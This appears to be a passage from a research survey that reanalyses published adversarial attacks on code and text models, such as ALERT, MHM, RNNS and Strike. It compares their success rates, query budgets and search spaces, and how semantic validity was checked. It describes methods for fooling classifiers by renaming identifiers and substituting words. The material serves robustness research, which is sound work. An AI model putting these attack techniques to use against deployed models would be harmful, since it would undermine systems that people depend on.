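In Zhang and colleagues' run, MHM failed on 60.34% of the clone pairs and averaged 972 queries over all of them. The failed searches therefore averaged at most 972/0.6034, or about 1,610 queries, even if the successful ones used no queries. Against GraphCodeBERT, the same calculation gives at most 543. Both limits are well below the 3,000 queries that 100 iterations of 30 names allow. In Du and colleagues' study the limit is about 3,560, so their failed searches could all have used 3,000. Either MHM stopped much earlier in Zhang and colleagues' run or the two groups counted queries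 differently. If it stopped earlier, some of Du and colleagues' higher success rate came from a longer search.

ALERT's success rate may also depend on the group's setup. Against CodeGPT on clone detection, it was 6.59% in Du and colleagues' study and 12.49% in Duan and colleagues' later one, even though the two teams may have attacked the same checkpoints. Duan and colleagues list clean accuracies of 96.32% for CodeBERT and 96.52% for CodeGPT on clone detection, the same values as Du and colleagues' F1 scores. Both studies also report a BLEU-4 of 18.75 for CodeBERT on summarization. Du and colleagues released their materials, so Duan's team may have reused the checkpoints, or it may have copied the scores.

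On summarization, ALERT's success rate against CodeBERT rose from 48.58% to 62.50%. Duan and colleagues left out summaries that already scored zero before the attack, which, if anything, should have lowered the rate. If the checkpoints were the same, most of these differences must come from the attack's code or settings, or from the choice of summarization inputs. Du and colleagues describe limited changes to the original attack code, mainly to data loading and a few parameters, while Duan and colleagues used the official implementations with their recommended settings.

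The published figures rule out the data as the cause of the halved clone result and show that a checkpoint could produce a change that large. They also make it fairly clear that MHM didn't run under the same conditions everywhere. But they can't separate the effect of Du and colleagues' checkpoint from that of their version of ALERT. Running each group's copy of ALERT on the other group's checkpoint would separate the two effects and take only four runs over the 4,000 pairs.

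### Devign, OWASP and Juliet

The gap is far larger on vulnerability detection, where the choice of dataset matters most. ALERT fooled CodeBERT on more than half of the eligible Devign functions in both studies that tried it, but on only 4.23% and 1.67% of the eligible OWASP functions. Across all the models in these papers, ALERT's success rate was at least 52% on Devign and at most 17.3% on OWASP.

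Clean accuracy doesn't explain this difference very well. A classifier that gets 64% of Devign right must be close to guessing on many inputs, and one that gets 98.70% of OWASP right is presumably confident on nearly all of them. Yet MHM succeeded on 57.12% of inputs against the same OWASP checkpoint on which ALERT succeeded on 4.23%, and that is more than MHM achieved against CodeBERT on Devign in the RNNS paper. The OWASP model was therefore easy enough to fool by renaming, but not with the names and search that ALERT used. The low ALERT figure describes a combination of attack and dataset, and isn't evidence that accurate vulnerability detectors are robust.

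Devign and OWASP also differ in language and origin, and none of these papers varies one of those properties while holding the others fixed.

Duan and colleagues' Juliet results are hard to interpret because they look like Devign results. The dataset sizes and CodeBERT accuracy match Devign's, and ALERT's success rates are similar. ALERT reached 50.49% against CodeBERT, compared with 52.29% and 53.62% on Devign, and 76.36% against CodeT5, compared with 76.66% on Devign. In Du and colleagues' study, however, ALERT succeeded on less than 1% of inputs from Juliet's Java programs.

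This doesn't prove that the programs came from Devign. The two CodeT5 checkpoints have different clean accuracies, 63.62% and 67.02%, and Juliet's C programs may be much harder to classify than its Java ones. Duan and colleagues also managed to run 1,538 of CodeBERT's 1,742 eligible functions inside Juliet's source files, which suggests that the programs came from Juliet. For now, I would treat the match as an unexplained coincidence and leave those rows out of any comparison between datasets.

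### Same data, newly trained victims

*Evaluate-and-Purify* comes closest to repeating Du and colleagues' experiment. It uses the same datasets and pre-trained models, but its clean scores differ slightly, so the checkpoints must be new. The table shows how many points each success rate changed from the 2023 study to the 2025 one.

| Victim and task | ALERT | MHM | WIR-Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, clones | −3.4 | −10.5 | −6.3 |
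| CodeBERT, vulnerabilities | −2.6 | −15.2 | −3.2 |
| CodeBERT, summaries | −9.2 | −3.3 | −9.3 |
| CodeGPT, clones | +6.4 | +5.0 | +2.5 |
| CodeGPT, vulnerabilities | +0.3 | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| CodeGPT, summaries | +7.8 | +5.1 | +7.9 |
| PLBART, clones | +1.4 | +0.2 | +4.4 |
| PLBART, vulnerabilities | −2.1 | +6.5 | −0.7 |
| PLBART, summaries | +5.1 | +1.0 | +2.9 |

The average change, ignoring direction, is 4.8 points. I find it more informative that the attacks moved together. In eight of the nine rows, all three success rates rose or all three fell, which would be expected in only two or three rows if each had moved independently. This pattern mostly fits a change of checkpoint, which shifts the success rate of every attack on that victim, whereas a change to one attack's code would shift only that attack's rate.

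CodeBERT became harder to fool on all three tasks and CodeGPT became easier, which is a little odd because each task has its own fine-tuned checkpoint. Perhaps the two groups fine-tuned each model with different settings, such as the maximum input length, and kept those settings across tasks. Clean scores don't predict whether a model became easier or harder to fool. CodeGPT's accuracy on OWASP rose from 97.45% to 98.95%, yet all three attacks did better against it.

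On summarization with CodeGPT, ALERT's success rate rose from 23.50% to 31.28%, MHM's from 87.11% to 92.25% and WIR-Random's from 52.90% to 60.83%. A different random choice of test programs could account for about two points of ALERT's change. The newer CodeGPT, whose BLEU-4 was a little lower, may also have written more summaries that scored zero before any attack, each of which might count as a success. But this can't explain the whole rise, because MHM's increase would require about 40% of inputs to be new successes of this kind, and ALERT's rate would then have reached at least 54%.

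Du and colleagues' conclusion that CodeGPT resists attacks better than the other two victims doesn't hold for the new checkpoints. With these three attacks on these three tasks, the success rate was lowest against CodeGPT in six out of nine cases in 2023, but in only two out of nine in 2025. The conclusion had already failed on other datasets, and it now fails on the original ones too.

The order of the attacks was much more consistent. MHM ranked above WIR-Random, and WIR-Random above ALERT, in all 18 cases, covering every victim and task in both studies, although individual success rates differed between the studies by as much as 15 points.

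### Which attack comes out ahead

The ranking of ALERT and MHM changes with the setup. ALERT beat the MHM variant in all six comparisons in Yang and colleagues' paper. MHM beat ALERT in all nine of Du and colleagues' comparisons and all nine in *Evaluate-and-Purify*. In Zhang and colleagues' paper, MHM was ahead on ten victim models and ALERT on eight.

The tables may explain why the first of these results differs from the rest. ALERT's success rates were nearly the same in Yang's and Zhang's experiments, but MHM's were roughly twice as high in Zhang's on clone detection and more than three times as high for CodeBERT on authorship attribution. The main known difference is that Zhang and colleagues let MHM choose names from its own vocabulary.

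Zhang and colleagues' mixed results differ between two groups of tasks. MHM was ahead on seven of nine victims on the three tasks from the ALERT paper, while ALERT was ahead on six of nine on three datasets where the model has to recognize which programming exercise a program solves. A paper that tested only one group would have reported a fairly clear winner, but which attack won would have depended on the group. In five of the 18 comparisons, the gap is under two points, which is smaller than some of the differences between Yang's and Zhang's runs of ALERT.

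Whether ALERT or MHM makes more queries also varies by study. According to Yang and colleagues, ALERT made about half as many queries as their MHM variant. In the RNNS paper, ALERT made more queries than MHM against 12 of 18 victims, and in Du and colleagues' study it did so in eight of nine cases. In Zhang and colleagues' results for clone detection with CodeBERT, ALERT made more than twice as many queries as MHM. MHM probably ran with different limits in these studies, so they don't settle which attack needs fewer queries.

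BeamAttack's lead over ALERT also depends on who measures it. Du and colleagues, who designed BeamAttack, found it ahead in every comparison they ran. *Evaluate-and-Purify* reports it ahead in seven of nine. Both exceptions are on OWASP. With PLBART, ALERT led by 15.21% to 12.27%. With CodeBERT, the two attacks were effectively tied, since 1.67% and 1.62% differ by about two programs out of nearly 4,000.

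### What 109 files can show

Yang and colleagues' authorship rates all fit a total of 109 eligible files, and one of them, the MHM variant's 19.27% against CodeBERT, fits no other total up to 132. With that total, each attack fooled this many files:

| Victim | MHM variant | ALERT, greedy stage only | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 21 | 33 | 39 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 35 | 51 | 67 |

The stated clean accuracies imply about 119 correct files for CodeBERT and 118 for GraphCodeBERT. The shortfall for CodeBERT would make sense if Yang and colleagues had attacked the RNNS paper's checkpoint, which got 109 files right. But that explanation doesn't fit GraphCodeBERT, because the RNNS paper's GraphCodeBERT checkpoint got 102 files right and Yang and colleagues' rates don't fit 102. If some files had no variable to rename, that could have left 109 for both of Yang and colleagues' victims, and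 the match with the RNNS paper's CodeBERT count would be a coincidence.

Working back from percentages to whole files also turns up something odd in Zhang and colleagues' baselines. Unlike RNNS's own rates, some of theirs don't fit the number of files that the victim classified correctly, even if one allows for the authors cutting off extra digits instead of rounding:

- ALERT's 34.98% against CodeBERT isn't possible for any whole number of successes out of 132 files or fewer.
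- MHM's 64.70% against CodeBERT could be 66 out of 102 or 77 out of 119, but not any number out of 109.
- MHM's 66.97% against CodeT5 fits only 73 out of 109, although that victim classified 117 files correctly.

These figures may be averages over several runs, misprints, or results for slightly different sets of files. RNNS and its baselines may not have been tested on exactly the same inputs for this task.

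On larger datasets, a single percentage can rule out a total but reveals little about which total is correct. With around 1,700 eligible functions, a percentage with two decimals fits roughly one in six possible totals. Yang and colleagues' 35.66% on Devign can't be a share of the 1,742 functions that CodeBERT classified correctly, because 621 successes would give 35.65% and 622 would give 35.71%. They presumably left out some functions that had no local variable.

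Small test sets also make the success rates imprecise. If the 109 files are a random sample of similar programs, the standard error of a success rate *s* on *n* files is the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*. ALERT succeeded on 39 of the 109 files, which gives a standard error of 4.6 points and a 95% margin of error 1.96 times as large, or 9 points. Its true success rate on similar programs could therefore be from about 27% to 45%. For the same attack and victim, the margin is 2.3 points on Devign and 1.4 on clone detection. Averaging ten runs of the attack wouldn't help much, since each run would use the same 109 files.

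Two attacks run on the same files can be compared more precisely, because only the files where one succeeds and the other fails matter. ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 39 files, 18 more than the MHM variant did. The evidence for ALERT is weakest if the two attacks never succeeded on the same file, which would leave 39 files where only ALERT succeeded and 21 where only the variant did. Even then, two equally good attacks would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time, so ALERT's lead is probably real despite the small dataset.

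RNNS's lead over MHM against GraphCodeBERT is much weaker evidence. The printed rates correspond to successes on 82 and 77 of 102 files, a gap of five. The gap is most convincing if RNNS succeeded on every file that MHM did and five more. Even then, if the two attacks were equally good, all five of those files would favor the same attack about 6% of the time. GraphCodeBERT still counts as one of the 18 victims on which RNNS had the highest success rate.

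## Experiments that hold the search space or the budget fixed

One attack may outperform another because it searches better, has more candidates to try, or makes more queries. Most comparisons of attacks on code change all three at once. Isolating the effect of one requires holding the other two fixed. Researchers who attack text classifiers did this first, and a few experiments on code come close to it.

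### Ten searches in three search spaces

Yoo and colleagues objected that studies introducing new search algorithms for text attacks usually also changed which words the search could use. Their most severe example was an attack based on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, the technique behind MHM. Its developers reported that it beat a genetic attack, but only the genetic attack had constraints to preserve the text's meaning.

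Their benchmark therefore fixes three search spaces in advance. One takes replacements from a word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, one from WordNet (a database of synonyms and related words), and one from HowNet (which describes words by their basic units of meaning). All three require the new word to be the same part of speech as the original and set a similarity threshold of 0.9, though they measure similarity differently.

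Yoo and colleagues ran ten searches in each space: plain greedy search, beam search with two widths, five greedy searches that fix the order of the words beforehand, a genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization (PSO). No search could change the same word twice. They also modified the published genetic and swarm attacks, which could otherwise produce texts outside the search space. The victims were BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. These are the results for BERT:

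| Texts | Success rate | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | Plain greedy search | 39.5% | 63.2% | 93.2% |
| | Range over ten searches | 29.9–47.2% | 53.7–74.9% | 72.3–96.6% |
| Short movie reviews | Plain greedy search | 20.6% | 59.4% | 78.6% |
| | Range over ten searches | 17.0–21.8% | 53.4–65.8% | 48.8–82.4% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | Plain greedy search | 19.8% | 49.6% | 87.3% |
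| | Range over ten searches | 18.3–20.1% | 46.2–52.6% | 68.4–89.4% |

On Yelp, changing the search space alone raises greedy search's success rate by 54 points, while the best and worst algorithms in the first space are 17 points apart. When a paper introduces a new algorithm and a looser search space together, it is easy to mistake a gain from the space for a gain from the algorithm.

The choice of algorithm also matters more in some spaces than in others. On short movie reviews, the ten searches differ by at most 5 points with embedding neighbours but by up to 34 with HowNet. An experiment in a single tight space could make all algorithms look about equally good. This may apply to Wen and colleagues' comparison on code, where five of seven searches finished within a point of each other. A pool of more than 30 names per variable might have separated them.

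PSO had the highest success rate overall, averaging 1.2 points above beam search with a width of eight, but it made 6.3 times as many queries. On Yelp, which has longer texts, PSO gained 2.8 points with about three times as many queries. On the shorter texts, it gained about a tenth of a point, and the ratio of queries was usually higher. When calculating the 6.3 figure, Yoo and colleagues excluded one extreme case in which PSO needed 1,248 queries and beam search needed 18. Including it raises the ratio to 10.8.

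These query figures are averages over successful attacks only, so they aren't comparable with the AMQ figures for code. Against BERT on Yelp with embedding neighbours, every search failed on more than half of the reviews, and the averages leave out those failures.

### Why the best algorithm depends on the cap

Yoo and colleagues also measured success at a range of query caps, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. On both sets of reviews, the searches that rank words beforehand succeed more often at low caps, but plain greedy search and beam search overtake them at higher caps. The genetic algorithm and PSO lag behind.

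A text of 20 words with five possible replacements each shows why the curves cross. A ranked search first runs the victim model once per word, which takes 20 queries, and then tries the five replacements for each word in order, for a total of at most 120 queries. Plain greedy search tries every replacement for every word before it makes its first change, which takes 100 queries. The second change takes another 95, and changing all 20 words takes 1,050 in total. Beam search with a width of eight carries eight texts forward after the first step and can make up to 7,700 queries.

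At a cap of 50 queries, the ranked search has processed six words, while plain greedy search hasn't finished choosing its first. By 120 queries, the ranked search has nothing left to try, so raising the cap further doesn't change its success rate. Greedy search continues and chooses each new word based on the changes it has already made, so it can succeed on some inputs that the ranked search missed because its order is fixed.

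On sentence pairs, ranking the words first can take more queries than trying every replacement, because the inputs are short and often have few allowed replacements. With embedding neighbours as replacements, plain greedy search needed 7 queries per successful attack on BERT, while the search that ranks words by masking them needed 22. Visiting words in random order avoids the ranking queries, but against BERT it did better than the ranked searches only at the smallest query caps.

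*BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research* (Ghosh and Rusert, 2024) uses binary search to find influential words with fewer ranking queries. On Yelp, this saved 72 queries per attack, or 32%, and reduced the attack's effectiveness by 5 points. That trade-off might help someone with a cap of 150 queries but would hurt someone with a cap of 10,000.

Later studies of attackers who see only the predicted label also found that population-based searches start slowly. In *TextHacker* (2022), a genetic algorithm and PSO were far behind the paper's own attack on long film reviews up to 2,000 queries, then improved quickly but never caught up. *LBA* (2026) reports how much of the text was changed and how similar it stayed to the original at different query budgets. Its attack kept improving on both measures as the budget grew, so extra queries can also make the edits smaller.

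Functions usually have far fewer variables than reviews have words, so the two greedy rules are closer in query count on code. For five variables with eight occurrences and thirty candidate names each, ALERT's ranked greedy stage makes at most 190 queries. Strike's renaming stage, which compares all remaining variables before each change, makes at most 450. Wen and colleagues' results fit the pattern seen in attacks on text. Reranking the variables after every rename gained one point over a fixed order and took about a quarter more queries.

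### Does the search matter at all?

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) disputed the value of benchmarks like this one. It used Yoo and colleagues' framework and the embedding-neighbour space, and added very simple baselines. One baseline visits the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each, and keeps it if it lowers the victim model's confidence. On movie reviews, this baseline succeeded on 11.5% of inputs with about 5 queries, while PSO reached 22.0% with 2,456. A version that makes repeated passes over the text reached 17.3% with 15 queries.

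The constraints leave the search space nearly empty. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, a word in the embedding has 0.72 neighbours on average, and the other constraints remove some of those. When Berger and colleagues dropped the constraints, nearly every search method succeeded on almost all inputs. Repeated random search reached a 98.7% success rate with 16 queries, and plain greedy search reached 100% with 1,112. They concluded that the constraints were too strict and the tasks too easy for useful research on search algorithms.

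This is a strong objection to experiments at either extreme, but not to those in between. Berger and colleagues didn't test the HowNet space, where the success rates of Yoo and colleagues' searches ranged from 48.8% to 82.4% on the same movie reviews. The repeated random search could also change a word more than once, so it had a larger search space than most of the other methods.

Random choice also does worse on long texts. Lv and colleagues ran the repeated random search on long film reviews, where it lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 62.8% with 125 queries. Their own attack, BufferSearch, lowered it to 11.7%, but it used 502 queries, which may explain some of the gap. When Lv and colleagues gave BufferSearch and two older greedy attacks the same query caps, BufferSearch had several times as many successes at the lowest caps, but the three success rates converged as the cap rose, so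 the size of an attack's lead can depend heavily on the cap.

Comparing a full search with a single attempt doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect either. In *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models that make calibrated decisions, a single proposed change flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. Attacks that finished within 24 queries already accounted for 29.0%. The paper attributes the gain to a larger budget, a choice among candidates and feedback from the victim model, without separating the three. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (2024) gives better evidence about feedback. Within a fixed search space, searches that used the victim model's class probabilities beat both blind search and searches that used only the predicted label.

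Grouping attacks by budget doesn't make their success rates comparable if they use different replacements. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) groups text attacks into low, medium and high budgets. Two attacks in the low group averaged 42 and 53 queries on film reviews, but one succeeded on 39.6% of inputs and the other on 65.2%. The attacks differ in both replacements and search method, so the 11 extra queries are unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

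### The nearest experiments on code

No experiment on code matches the full text design, but several hold part of it fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Changed on purpose | Also free to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT and an MHM variant | Names, victims, inputs | Search algorithm | Query limit |
| RNNS, PSO and hashing | Search space, victims | Search algorithm | Query limit, tuning |
| RNNS with and without name limits | Search rule, steps per variable | Allowed names | Number of names that pass the filter |
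| Strike with stages removed | Victims, remaining stages | Allowed edits | Query limit |
| Strike with larger settings | Victim, task | Pool sizes, search width, patience | Candidates and queries together |

Yang and colleagues tested MHM-NS, a variant of MHM that chose names from the same set as ALERT. It succeeded on 35.66% of functions against CodeBERT on Devign, compared with 49.42% for ALERT's greedy stage and 53.62% for the full ALERT attack. ALERT's lead must therefore come from its search algorithm or its query limit.

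For most functions, the query limit can be ruled out as the reason for the greedy stage's higher success rate, even without a curve of success against queries. Raising a search's cap can't reduce its successes. On a function with five variables that each occur eight times, the greedy stage finishes within 190 queries, while MHM-NS may continue to 3,000. If every function were like this, the greedy stage would reach its full 49.42% success rate at any cap from 190 to 3,000, and MHM-NS would reach at most 35.66%. With 30 names per variable, a function would need about 80 variables before the greedy stage could make more than 3,000 queries. The greedy stage also beat MHM-NS in the other five combinations of task and model, so it is very probably the better search with these names. It is unknown which search does better below 190 queries.

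ALERT's genetic stage is harder to judge. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2022) explain in *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* that a greedy search with a fixed order covers only a tiny part of the search space. With five variables and thirty replacement names for each, it covers about 150 of 28.6 million variants. Two attacks with the same search space may therefore be able to reach very different parts of it.

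The genetic stage can combine renames that the greedy stage never tried together. For GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution, it raised the success rate from 46.79% to 61.47%, or 16 more files out of 109. But it can make up to 1,600 more queries on a function with five variables. Yang and colleagues didn't give the greedy stage the same extra queries, for instance by restarting it with the variables in a different order. The gain could therefore come from the new combinations or the larger budget.

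Zhang and colleagues ran two attacks designed for text in the same search space as RNNS. One was PSO, and the other came from Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*. It uses locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) to group similar variants, and tests only one from each group when it ranks the words. The victims were three CodeBERT models:

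| Task | RNNS | PSO | LSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, Devign | 69.18%, 588 queries | 63.63%, 3,945 | 26.62%, 322 |
| Authorship | 73.39%, 1,030 | 52.29%, 4,350 | 19.26%, 459 |
| Exercises, Java250 | 75.12%, 816 | 47.30%, 5,076 | 31.58%, 397 |

RNNS succeeds more often than PSO on all three tasks, using between a seventh and a quarter as many queries. On text, by contrast, PSO was slow but often the most successful attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PSO performs poorly on code because a variable has many more possible names than a word has synonyms. PSO may also have been poorly tuned, since they treated both text attacks as minor baselines.

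The LSH result is weaker evidence about the search algorithm. On text, Maheshwary and colleagues tested their attack in each baseline's own search space, where it made 75% fewer queries and lost less than 2% in success. On code, its success rate was 43 to 54 points lower than that of RNNS. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the hashing spreads the useful names unevenly over the groups. The attack also relies on a separately trained attention model to pick out important words, and a poor model would make it try the wrong variables first.

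LSH may also have stopped too early. It failed on 73.4% of the Devign functions and averaged 322 queries per function, so a failed search averaged at most 322/0.734, or about 440 queries. RNNS can make up to 1,880 queries on a function with five variables. The comparison fixes the search space but not the budget, and RNNS's lead could be much smaller than 43 points at a cap of 400 queries.

### Same search, different candidates

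Zhang and colleagues also ran RNNS with the same search rule but without its limits on a new name's similarity and length. Against CodeBERT on authorship attribution, the success rate rose from 73.39% (80 of 109 files) to 91.74% (100 of 109), while the average number of queries fell from 1,030 to 448.

Success rose for all 18 victims, by 6.8 points on average. Zhang and colleagues give the maximum gain as 8.35% in their text, but their table shows larger gains for five victims. The largest is 18.35 points, so the figure in the text is probably missing a digit. They also write that removing the limits increased the number of queries in only three cases, but the table shows four.

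This is the closest experiment on code to Yoo and colleagues' comparison of search spaces, and its results agree with theirs. A looser search space can both raise the success rate and lower the query count, because searches that succeed stop early. A paper that compared the unlimited version with someone else's constrained attack could therefore report better results on both measures without improving the search.

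Queries didn't always fall, however. For CodeBERT on clone detection, their average number rose from 666 to 956, while success rose from 46.50% to 50.66%. This may be because the limits left some variables with fewer names than the 60 that RNNS can try at each step, so the constrained search ran out of names sooner. If so, the experiment changed the effective budget as well as the search space.

Duan and colleagues also changed the search space, by removing parts of Strike. Averaged over three tasks, the full attack succeeded on 76.95% of inputs to CodeBERT. It succeeded on 63.04% without any structural rewrites and 28.89% without renaming. Renaming therefore contributes more than all the structural rewrites together. But removing a stage also removes its queries, and the ablation table has no query counts, so part of each drop could come from a shorter search.

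### Larger settings for the same attack

Duan and colleagues also varied Strike's settings on clone detection with CodeBERT. They tried 4 to 40 rewrites per block of code and 10 to 50 names per identifier. They also changed how many programs supplied the names, how many structural variants the search explored at once, and how long it continued without progress. Success levelled off around the default settings, while larger values sometimes increased the number of queries by a factor of two to four.

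Strike's default success rate here was 41.98%, with an average of 906 queries. A much longer search succeeded on few of the remaining clone pairs, which is evidence that the default settings weren't limiting Strike much on this victim. It doesn't show what a larger budget alone would do, because allowing more rewrites or names also enlarges the candidate pool. Changing the search width and patience settings comes closer to isolating the budget's effect. Duan and colleagues didn't repeat the test on other tasks or run it on the older attacks.

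Published success-versus-query curves for code models are hard to find. Duan and colleagues plot success against queries, but they give each attack only one point per task, averaged over three models, so the plot can't show the query budget at which one attack overtakes another.

The results for ALERT's greedy stage alone and for the full attack come closest to giving two points on one curve of success rate against queries. Overall, the full attack made nearly three times as many queries as the greedy stage. The extra stage raised the success rate by 4.2 points against CodeBERT on Devign, 1.2 against GraphCodeBERT on clone detection and 14.7 against GraphCodeBERT on authorship attribution. The success rate had thus nearly levelled off on clone detection but was still rising on authorship attribution, so a query cap that is generous for one task may cut the search short on another.

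## Whether successful attacks are valid programs

Removing RNNS's limits on new names raised its success rate without changing what the programs did. A looser rule might also allow programs that behave differently. Suppose a clone detector correctly judges two sorting functions to be equivalent, and an attack's edit makes one of them skip the last element. The functions are no longer clones, so a detector that changes its answer is right, yet the study would record a successful attack. The same problem arises in vulnerability detection if an edit accidentally removes the flaw.

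If only a share *v* of the recorded successes are valid, the success rate falls from *s* to *s* · *v*. For example, a rate of 60% becomes 48% if one success in five is invalid. The corrected rate may be slightly too low, because a search that rejected the invalid program would have continued and might have found a valid one.

### What each check can establish

*A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantics-preserving change as one where, on every possible input, the altered program returns the same value or raises the same exception as the original, has the same externally observable effects, and halts exactly when the original does. No general procedure can decide this for every pair of programs, so researchers rely on partial checks.

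| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The code follows the language's grammar | Whether it compiles or does the same thing |
| Scope and name rules | A rename covers every occurrence and clashes with no other name in the snippet | Clashes with names from outside the snippet, such as macros |
| Dependency checks | Reordered statements keep visible writes and reads of a variable in order | Interactions through files, global state or function calls |
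| Execution | The results match on the inputs tested | All other inputs |
| Embedding similarity | A model represents the two programs similarly | Behaviour |
| Human ratings | How natural or similar people find the code | Behaviour, unless the raters check it |
| Language-model judge | An estimate of those ratings for thousands of programs | Behaviour, and whether people would agree |

An attack's output must at least parse to be a valid program. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (2026) explains that arbitrary token changes easily cause syntax errors in code, so attacks typically rename only identifiers that the programmer defined. But code can still parse after a bad rename. If a function has variables `total` and `count`, renaming `total` to `count` merges them. Yang and colleagues prevent this in ALERT by accepting only new names that don't already occur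 in the snippet.

Embedding similarity is the weakest evidence about behaviour. Changing `<` to `<=` can make a loop run one time too many, but it changes a single token, so the two versions will usually have almost identical embeddings.

### Audits of supposedly safe changes

Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications with 94 transformations meant to preserve behaviour. They took 39 of these from four public code releases, applied them to Devign functions, and read up to 20 results for each. Twenty-three of the 39 changed what a function did. One moved a variable's definition into a `for` loop even though a second loop also used the variable. A renaming tool overlooked assembly code embedded in some C functions.

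A transformation failed the audit after a single bad result, so one that failed may have worked on nearly every function, and the 59% failure rate doesn't mean that 59% of the altered programs were wrong. The 16 transformations that passed may still be unsafe. Even 20 correct results out of 20 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence, and some of the 16 applied to only three functions in the test set.

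The audit also leaves out MHM and ALERT, because Hort and colleagues considered only releases with several transformations. It is more relevant to attacks that rewrite code structure. Du and colleagues based their StyleTransfer attack partly on RoPGen, one of the four audited releases, but wrote their own version. Hort and colleagues attribute some of the errors to edge cases that the original developers' data didn't contain. Many of these comparisons apply an old attack to a new dataset, which risks the same kind of error.

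Some changes break the strict definition even when the code works as intended. One of StyleTransfer's eight rewrites adds a log statement, which changes the program's output. Another adds a try-catch block, which is harmless only if the program still handles errors the same way. Neither change has to affect whether a function is vulnerable, so the correct label can stay the same even when a change fails the strict definition.

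Mahmud and colleagues had a better result with their own 14 transformations, which they built to test AI coding agents on whole Python projects. They applied each one at every possible place in three projects and ran the projects' test suites, nearly 43,000 tests in all. No test's outcome changed. They note that this doesn't prove that the transformations preserve behavior, since the tests don't cover everything the projects do. They also tested each transformation alone, on unaltered code, while their experiments combine three at a time.

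### Strike's static checks and execution test

Duan and colleagues tested validity in more detail than the other attack papers discussed here. They first applied a static check, which examines code without running it, to each kind of edit:

| Edit | Main requirements | Passed | Failed | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code insertion | Original statements unchanged; new ones assign to no existing variable and call no function | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
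| Control structure replacement | Same conditions, bodies and side effects | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |
| Statement reordering | Same statements, with visible dependencies in order | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Renaming | Consistent within its scope, with no name collision | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |

Rewriting control structures is the edit most likely to make a program invalid, and renaming is the least likely. Strike's success rate includes only programs that pass every applicable check. Duan and colleagues state this rule only for Strike, so the rates for ALERT, CODA and the other baselines may include programs that would have failed these checks.

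For vulnerability detection, they also put each altered function back into its original Juliet source file, changed nothing else, and compiled and ran both versions. They kept only cases where the original gave the same clear result three times. An altered vulnerable function had to trigger the same category of failure as the original, and an altered safe function had to finish normally and produce the same output.

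| | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible functions | 1,742 | 1,782 | 1,738 |
| Functions tested | 1,538 | 1,571 | 1,526 |
| Share of eligible functions tested | 88.29% | 88.16% | 87.80% |
| Altered versions that kept the original verdict | 98.61% | 98.78% | 98.39% |
| Success rate before the check | 98.82% | 98.71% | 97.83% |
| Success rate after the check | 97.57% | 97.62% | 96.35% |

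Both success rates cover only the tested functions. For CodeBERT, the verdict changed for about 21 altered functions, about 19 of which had counted as successes. Invalid programs therefore explain very little of Strike's success on the functions that ran.

The other 12% are harder to judge. Duan and colleagues excluded cases that they couldn't match to a source file, compile, run or classify reliably, and they acknowledge that this may introduce selection bias. Some exclusions, such as original programs with unstable results, have nothing to do with the attack. But Duan and colleagues don't separate originals that failed to compile from altered versions that did. If Strike's changes stopped a function from compiling, the test may have dropped it instead of counting it as an invalid success.

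Even if every altered version of an untested function were invalid, the published figures imply that the confirmed success rate over all eligible functions would still be about 86% for CodeBERT and CodeGPT and 85% for CodeT5. This worst case is very unlikely, since some functions must have dropped out for unrelated reasons. A count of originals that compiled when their altered versions didn't would considerably narrow the range of possible success rates.

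The test is also looser for vulnerable functions than for safe ones. An altered vulnerable function passes if it fails in the same way as the original, even if it computes something different first. The looser test is reasonable when the label concerns only the vulnerability, but passing it isn't evidence that the two functions behave identically.

Clone detection and summarization had no execution test because their benchmarks mostly contain isolated functions. Running a single Java method from BigCloneBench would require the class around it, its libraries and suitable inputs. The missing test matters most for clone detection, where the correct label depends on what the code does. Duan and colleagues offer static checks, embedding similarity and human ratings for these tasks, but say this evidence doesn't establish equivalence.

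### How natural people and GPT-4 find the names

An altered program can behave correctly and still look strange. Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to rate 100 C functions altered by ALERT, the original MHM, and their MHM variant that uses ALERT's candidate names. They drew the functions from a pool of 196 with at most 200 tokens each, where all three attacks had succeeded and had renamed at least one of the same variables. The raters saw the changed names highlighted but didn't know which attack had chosen them. They scored from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the new name "looks natural and preserves the original meaning".

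The original MHM's ratings averaged 1.86, although the paper's introduction gives 2.18. ALERT averaged 3.95, and the MHM variant scored slightly lower. Since the variant kept MHM's search and changed only the pool of names, the pool accounts for most of ALERT's advantage over the original. The ratings don't cover functions that only ALERT could attack successfully, where ALERT may have needed more renames or odder names.

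*Evaluate-and-Purify* gives a much less flattering picture of ALERT. Its team had GPT-4 score more than 50,000 successful adversarial programs for naturalness, also from 1 to 5, and compared the scores with those of six programmers:

| Attack | Average GPT-4 score | Same score as the human raters | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamAttack | 2.33 | 57% | 97% |
| ALERT | 1.94 | 49% | 90% |
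| WIR-Random | 1.18 | 82% | 100% |
| MHM | 1.16 | 86% | 100% |

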